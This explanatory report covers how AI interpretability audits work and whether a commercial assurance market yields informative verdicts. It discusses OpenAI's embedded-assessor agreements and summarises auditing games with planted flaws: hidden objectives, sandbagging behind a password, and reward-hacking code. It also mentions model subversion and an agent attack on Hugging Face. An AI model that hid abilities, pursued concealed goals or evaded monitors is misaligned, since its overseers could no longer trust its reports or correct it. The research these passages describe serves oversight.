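# Will a Commercial Market for AI Interpretability Assurance Produce Informative Signals?

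## What is interpretability assurance, and what makes a signal informative?

Interpretability assurance is a service in which an outside body examines the inner workings of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and gives an opinion on whether a claim about the model holds, for instance that it does not deceive its users. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal activity and structure to explain or predict what it does. Like an accountant's signed opinion on a company's books, the assurance is meant for people who cannot check the claim themselves. Companies have begun to sell examinations of AI models, and some developers, the companies that build the models, have begun to give outsiders access. In most current arrangements, the developer also selects the auditor. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* whose staff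 would work inside the company as assessors. How much anyone else learns from such work depends partly on the science and partly on who picks the auditor, who pays, and who decides what to publish.

### Reading a model from the inside

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs, and afterwards they normally stay fixed while people use the model. When someone types a question, the network turns the words into numbers, combines those with the weights, and passes the results from layer to layer until it produces an answer. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ with every input.

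Developers design the training process, but they don't set a model's numerical weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. A developer can therefore have all of a model's weights and still be unable to explain why it gave a certain answer. The mechanisms can be quite strange. For example, one small network learned clock arithmetic (addition that wraps around, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2) using Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

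Some interpretability researchers take a network apart and try to establish what each piece does. Others start from a concept, such as deception, and search the network's activations for a pattern that goes with it. Even choosing the right pieces is hard, because their functions are not known in advance and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues count a person as understanding a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets that person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. The narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" first meant reverse engineering a network in this way. The broader sense, which is the useful one for audits, covers any inspection of a model's internals, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that many researchers now use the term this way.

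*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for examining a model's internals as well as testing its behavior, and the standard terms for an auditor's level of access. With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs, runs the model and studies the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole system, including its weights and activations, and may also train the model further to look for dormant abilities. Grey-box access lies in between. In its broadest form, it lets the auditor run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying of the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. A model-internals audit is an external examination that draws on a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs,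 so it needs white-box access or something very close to it.

Their main argument against relying on output testing alone is that an auditor can't try every possible input. Finding one input that makes the model misbehave shows that a failure exists, but no finite number of good answers can guarantee that none exists unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model. A model can also give good answers for the wrong reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a test set full of such photographs would not reveal this. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also train the model to do well on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

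Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's opinions, to illustrate what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to activations can also record the network's internal activity during many such conversations and train a classifier, a simple program that guesses the user's politics from those recordings. If no classifier does better than chance, the model is apparently not carrying the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts that show no pandering. But a classifier that succeeds proves little, because a model can register a user's politics and ignore them, and a classifier that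 fails may just be a poor one.

The case for looking inside models has grown stronger as they improve. Output testing includes reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and that reasoning may be growing less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words. Lindsey expects this to weaken methods that rely on reading outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, which limited them to such methods, and that anything deeper was "highly limited".

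### Why outsiders might pay for a verdict

A buyer can inspect a chair before paying for it and judge a meal by eating it, but a patient may never find out whether an operation was necessary. Economists call goods like the operation credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Freedom from hidden flaws is a credence attribute of an AI model. A model can work well for a year and still have a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances, so a customer learns little about such flaws by using it. *AI Certification* (2021) distinguishes a harder case, the "Potemkin" attribute, which outsiders cannot identify at all without information from an insider. The internal workings of a model whose weights never leave its developer's servers fit that description well.

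Markets of this sort have a known problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, owners of good cars will decline to sell at that price, and the average car on offer gets worse. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI. A careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on safety. Buyers also cannot count on developers to volunteer the truth. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks. A credible outside verdict would let a careful developer prove its safety claims, and insurers, hospitals and government departments could use one shared examination instead of many amateur ones.

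Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* traces demand for assurance to regulation, liability and market expectations. It describes independent assurance as still underused, partly because assurers struggle to get access to AI systems.

Akerlof's used-car argument shows that an informative certificate would be worth paying for, but not that the certificates on sale will be informative. The audit is itself a credence good, so a buyer who cannot judge the model can seldom judge the audit either, and a careless developer would gladly pay for a lenient one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers may be incompetent, may be captured by those they certify, or may do no useful certifying, and cites TRUSTe, which provided privacy certification for websites, as a notable case.

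### The private finding and the public verdict

An audit produces a private finding, which the auditor gives to the developer, and a public verdict, which buyers, insurers, regulators and citizens are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a split, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. Two decent reasons for the split are that a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail would help anyone who wanted to break them, and that developers will not open their systems to an auditor who might publish trade secrets.

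A current arrangement shows how wide the gap can be. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the nonprofit laboratory will spend six weeks, from early December 2026, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The terms mention no access to weights or activations, so the review falls short of a model-internals audit. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and the report may contain no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. Limits on access can also make the private findings less informative. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports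 that another of the assessors, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

A market can do well at private findings and badly at public verdicts, or the reverse. Developers have good reason to want informative private findings, since a flaw costs less to fix before release than after a scandal, but much less reason to want informative public verdicts, at least on their own models. In the reverse case, an auditor might use an internal warning sign to sort good models from bad quite accurately, yet be unable to tell the developer what to fix.

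### A worked example

A verdict is an informative signal if sound and flawed models receive it with different probabilities, so that learning it should change a reader's belief. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability that a flawed model gets the verdict, divided by the probability that a sound model gets it. A ratio of 1 means that the verdict is worthless as evidence. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the more a reader should learn. The rule for using it, which is Bayes' theorem in its shortest form, works on odds:

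odds of a flaw after the verdict = odds of a flaw before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw and the other 900 are sound. An independent auditor passes 95% of the sound models and 40% of the flawed ones. A lenient auditor passes 99% of the sound models and 90% of the flawed ones. All these numbers are invented.

| Auditor | Sound models passed (of 900) | Flawed models passed (of 100) | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail |
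|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 855 | 40 | 4.5% | 57% |
| Lenient | 891 | 90 | 9.2% | 53% |

Before any audit, the chance that a model has a flaw is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A pass from the independent auditor has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, which lowers the chance to about 4.5%. A pass from the lenient auditor has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers it only to about 9.2%. An insurer willing to cover only models with less than a 5% chance of a flaw could therefore rely on the independent auditor's pass but not the lenient auditor's.

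The last column shows that a model failed by the lenient auditor is almost as likely to be flawed as one failed by the independent auditor. Leniency makes the audit less informative because fails become rare. The lenient auditor fails only 19 models and catches 10 of the 100 flawed ones, while the independent auditor fails 105 and catches 60.

Strictness alone does not make an auditor's results informative. An auditor who failed half of all models by tossing a coin would look very strict but have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Outsiders also cannot work out the ratio from an auditor's record of passes and failures. The lenient auditor passes 98.1% of models, but so would a perfect auditor in a market where only 1.9% of models had flaws. Telling the two apart requires knowing which of the passed models were flawed, and nobody can see that.

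An audit's private findings can make models safer even when its public verdicts do not help buyers choose between them. With the same numbers, suppose that developers successfully repair every flaw the independent auditor finds, and that the auditor then passes all 1,000 models. Only 40 flawed models remain, so the repairs have cut the share of flawed models from 10% to 4%. But because every model has the same pass, a buyer cannot use the verdicts to judge which of two models is more likely to be flawed.

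Information can be lost at three points between the model and the reader, and one of them is measurement. The independent auditor in the example is honest but still passes 40 flawed models because the tools don't detect the flaws. Changing the auditor's incentives would not recover that information.

The choice of auditor also affects how informative a pass is. If a developer may hire any auditor it likes, it can replace the independent auditor with the lenient one. The chance that a system that passes has a flaw then rises from 4.5% to 9.2%, even though the science hasn't changed. Developers may also shop for opinions, which means obtaining or sounding out several and using only the most favourable.

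The last is disclosure. If a developer can withhold a failing result, readers can't distinguish it from developers that never commissioned an audit. A published pass can also omit information readers need to interpret it, which is why Casper and colleagues want auditors' access and methods made public along with their results. Readers who don't know whether the auditor examined the model's internals or only asked it questions can't judge which likelihood ratio to apply to a pass.

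## Who sells and buys such audits at the end of 2026?

AI assurance at the end of 2026 consists of two trades. Audit firms check how a company manages its AI and write reports that the company can show to customers. Research groups test the most capable models, called frontier models, by agreement with the few developers that build them. Very little of this work involves examining a model's internals. The start-up Goodfire examines them as a business, but under its agreement with OpenAI, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

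### Audit firms and research groups

Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity, also sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Avani Desai, writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did an assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out.

Desai also points to a new joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously). It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1, and testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. Customers can recognise such a certificate across suppliers. But Desai describes its technical part as testing of agents, which doesn't require access to a model's weights or activations. The agreements between frontier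 developers and research groups produce written reports that each have their own scope and methods, so a buyer can't compare two developers' results directly.

The most important research groups here are METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo's activities are harder to classify because it also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Goodfire, Schellman and similar firms are commercial. Even a nonprofit that takes no fee depends on the developer for access, and the developer can decline to invite it back. An insurer or hospital that wanted its own examination of a closed model's internals would also need the developer's permission.

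### The terms before 2026

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests of such things as deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. Some could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In other cases, OpenAI ran the experiments and asked outsiders to review the method, or invited specialists to try the model on problems from their own fields.

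OpenAI offered to pay all of these assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some declined. No payment depended on the result, so OpenAI was not directly buying a pass, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

The contracts were stricter about publication. In the excerpts OpenAI released, an assessor needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Confidential material included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so an assessor could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

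One edit that a client requested in this period is public. In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst uses of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and its report described how OpenAI followed up, mentioning differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove that passage because it treats such drafts as confidential. METR complied and noted that its conclusions did not change (METR, 2025). The cut was small, but it removed information about how the client responded to the auditor's advice, which outsiders have good reason to care about.

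METR used a more formal split between private and public reports for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and extensive non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote a public report after the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for new model releases, which is sensible because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

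In September 2026 developers promised outside evaluators more access, after details of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had alarmed the field. Anthropic said it would host evaluators with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. These evaluators are usually called embedded assessors because they work inside the company.

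### Goodfire

Goodfire sells software for examining and adjusting the internals of neural networks. Its first product, Ember, let programmers access the internal features of openly available models and turn those features up or down. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and a $150 million round in February 2026 that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

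OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. No sale followed, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell to OpenAI.

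OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. That is strong evidence of demand for interpretability, but not for interpretability assurance. A developer that buys an interpretability company gets better tools and more researchers, while everyone else loses a possible independent auditor.

The two companies instead signed an agreement, which OpenAI announced on 16 November along with its agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends). OpenAI's researchers are to use the findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what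 it learns as the work goes on.

Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and that seems right. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer. If Goodfire's tools reveal during training that a model has started to deceive its graders, OpenAI can change the training before anybody uses the model. But Goodfire's stated task is to help improve the models, and it has not committed to failing those that fall short, so outsiders shouldn't take its presence at OpenAI as a sign that the models have passed an audit.

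If Goodfire did issue a verdict on an OpenAI model, readers would need to consider Goodfire's ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is a client that was once interested in acquiring Goodfire and might be again. Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, owns part of Goodfire. Anthropic could gain from bad news about OpenAI, while Goodfire could lose an important customer. Anthropic's stake may be too small to influence anything, but readers would want to know its size.

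Goodfire's refusal to be acquired suggests that its leaders highly value independence. The refusal may also have been commercial, because rival developers might not open their models to a subsidiary of OpenAI. Goodfire will also be helping to debug the training it might later have to judge. Desai raises the same concern about audit firms, whose objectivity deserves scrutiny if they helped design the controls under review.

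### What the other assessors agreed to

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research looks much more like an audit, because it gives Apollo specific claims to test about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each could be false, so Apollo could in principle reach a conclusion unfavorable to OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this design in September, saying that evaluators should set out to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

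Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

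In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, or records showing the gap, before publishing this. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

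METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, but it can also reward cheating that it fails to detect. METR can sample outputs from checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different stages of the run) and read transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

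Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot review of OpenAI's internal tests, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff for the review and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. If the two organizations disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

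None of the four agreements with OpenAI grants the employee-level access that Anthropic pledged in September. According to NPR, a recent report by the outside group METR on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models by itself.

The table sets the four agreements side by side. A dash marks a term that the accounts above leave out.

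| Assessor and developer | Scope | Length | Payment | Access | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training; alignment | — | — | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Some findings, as work proceeds; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | — | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI may request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, with the right to explain limits |
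| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitors under discussion | — | — | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Independent, within OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models, chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI may request them for non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

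Under OpenAI's general terms, all four of its assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay. It had signalled this in September, when its principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. If publication is delayed, a customer may already be relying on a model by the time its problems are made public.

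These terms let Apollo and Transluce describe the conditions they worked under, whereas the terms of the 2025 contracts were confidential. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined three requests for access to records can trust a clean report less, even without knowing what those records contain.

The agreements in the table involve very little analysis of model internals. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mainly work from outputs, transcripts, records and documents. Goodfire is the only assessor with a stated assignment to analyse internals, which makes its work the closest to a model-internals audit. But its duty to the public is the least clearly defined, so its work is also the furthest from assurance.

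### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Most of the criticism has concerned the gap between Altman's promise and the agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outside researchers by telling them what they are missing. An assessor that can request only records it already knows about will have trouble finding a problem nobody has mentioned.

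Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. There seems to be little dispute about the facts.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

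Part of the reply is fair. An assessor does not need to read every message in a company to test a well-defined claim, and a pilot can show which restrictions cause problems. But the claim of "no standards" is only partly true, because researchers had published detailed proposals before OpenAI signed any agreement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. Transluce's agreement includes such a route, but neither a six-week visit nor a four-month one is continuous assessment.

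A more damaging complaint is that the limits could prevent any conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might not reach a definitive finding. If so, Apollo might report "we could not determine whether the claim holds" for a sound model and a flawed one alike, and that result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI could still truthfully say that independent experts had spent four months examining its models, and readers who noticed the headline but skipped the limitations would come away more confident than the evidence allows.

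### The White House Accord

The largest push to hire auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

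The companies agreed on the following dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

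Nobody has settled who counts as an auditor. Desai complains that the Accord does not define independence or the necessary qualifications, and has no rule on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that favoured established auditors. The argument about undercutting is still good, and it resembles Akerlof's argument about used cars. If any auditor will do, a firm that spends months on an audit has to compete on price with one that spends a week.

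Strict qualifications could also exclude people whose expertise is needed. An accountant may know a lot about evidence and independence but very little about neural networks, and many interpretability researchers have never worked under an auditor's professional rules. Desai accepts that assurance needs both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

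It is also unclear what the auditors would examine. According to Desai, the September text has outsiders assess whether a company's controls work, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has them hired "to monitor model safety", which is a different job. Monitoring a model means watching what it does, whereas an audit firm could check that a company followed its own procedures without running a model at all. The statement also mentions controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, a natural concern after the Hugging Face attack. A company could satisfy this wording without letting anyone examine its models' internals.

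A company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards, which it writes itself, are due. An auditor that starts on time may have to begin without knowing what the company will count as adequate, or apply its own criteria and hope the client accepts them.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Signatories can meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract, even if the first report takes a year. OpenAI says its four November agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If the administration agrees, OpenAI met the hiring deadline six weeks early with two short pilots, a study of one training run and some help with debugging. No signatory appears to have announced a new auditor in the first days after the 3 December meeting, but most of the month is left, so it is too early to tell who will comply.

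A company that misses the dates faces no penalty under the Accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). It might be embarrassed, since the commitments are public and the other five companies made the same ones. But embarrassment deters best when outsiders can see the failure. They can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the auditor will be thorough.

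## How much can an audit of a model's internals reveal?

The tools limit how informative even an honest auditor's verdict can be, and at the end of 2026 that limit looks fairly low. Researchers have sometimes found something in a model's internals that its outputs did not reveal, but in most controlled comparisons, reading the internals added little to skilful questioning of the model. Few of those comparisons measured false alarms.

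### How the main methods work

A probe is a small classifier, like the one that guesses a user's politics from a chatbot's activations. To build a probe for deception, an auditor collects some passages in which a model answers honestly and others in which it deceives, runs them through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Each recording is a long list of numbers, h. A training program then looks for a second list, w, and a constant, b, that make this score high for the deceptive passages and low for the honest ones:

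score = w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in w by its counterpart in h and adding up the results. The auditor scores ordinary text, sets an alarm level above nearly all of those scores, and then scores the model under examination. Probes take little compute to run, but a probe detects whatever distinguished the two sets of passages, which may not be deception. If the deceptive passages contained more negatives, for example, the probe may detect negatives instead.

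Probes work only for a concept that the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder offers a list of candidates instead. It is a second network, which researchers train to break each activation into a few "features" from a very long list and then to rebuild the activation from them. Training tries to make this sum small:

(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

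The number λ sets the penalty for using features, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers then collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and another AI model usually labels the feature from these examples. An auditor can check whether any features active during an answer have worrying labels. However, the labels are guesses, and the features may not be the ones the audited network uses.

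An auditor with versions of a model from before and after further training can run the same text through both and subtract one set of activations from the other. What the versions share mostly cancels out, leaving traces of what the training changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on "Taboo" models, which researchers had trained to keep a word secret. Translating the differences into text recovered the word for most of the models. The method requires the earlier version, which a developer may not want to hand over, and it can't reveal a flaw that both versions have.

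The translation came from a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain much of the same information.

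No step in this training checks whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. In the same way, "the guest with the martini" can pick out the right person at a party even if the glass holds water.

False claims are common enough that Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which another model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because on two of their tests the tool eventually got worse even as it got better at rebuilding activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation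 and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that a different scoring rule slows the growth of invented content.

The descriptions can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the age group of a blog's author, the era of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. It nearly always guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the tool brought out knowledge the model couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone. For questions like these, an auditor who has a strong enough model to read the text may not need the internals.

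### Auditing games and planted flaws

Researchers can score an auditing method only if they know the right answer, so they plant a flaw in a model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) and then ask auditors to find the flaw.

The best-known early game of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Four teams examined a model that its makers had trained to pursue high scores from its graders and to conceal this objective. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but by itself it doesn't show how much they learned from the model's internals and how much from questioning it. It also gives no false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that the game did not include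 sound models built to look suspicious.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench as a repeatable test. It consists of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted the behaviours in two ways and used two further kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

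The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tools, which had a helper model write many varied prompts and didn't use the internals, raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with the easiest group of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

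The agents were part of the problem. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about programming contest formats, a direct clue to the model's hidden habit of writing code that only passes the tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same tool, so these numbers probably understate what the internals contain.

AuditBench doesn't measure a false-alarm rate either, because all 56 models have a flaw and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. One of the tools adjusts a model's activations to push it towards honesty, but this often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

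Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the game that comes closest to a real audit. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. An auditor who misses it may certify a dangerous model as weak. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages halfway through an answer. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompting and deception probes, and then another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

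| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

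In that phase the blue team flagged all three sound models and one of the two flawed ones. Taken at face value, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it should have made a customer more confident that the model was sound. Five models are far too few for an estimate, and the red team was trying to cause these mistakes, which a developer has no reason to do with its own sound models. Still, the blue team wrongly flagged every sound model in the only auditing game here where that mistake was possible.

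Internals were more informative than outputs in this game, but the blue team didn't benefit. Most of its mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also responded to harmless quirks, including a habit of using double negatives, and the team didn't trust them. Being allowed to train the models helped the team more. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance, though this sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

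Access to a model's internals might appear to help an auditor only because the auditor never asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. A third of the models would explain their rule truthfully when prompted, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third confidently described a wrong one. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

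When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best, with 81.8% of predictions correct against 79.4% for the best method using internals. That method got 79.7% right when the explanations were missing and 78.7% when they were misleading, compared with 75.0% in both cases for an auditor that saw only the decisions. The successful methods estimate how strongly each fact in the input pushes the decision one way or the other. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, which maps the paths that information takes through a network. Every model had a rule to find, so Pando doesn't measure false alarms either.

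### Flaws that nobody planted

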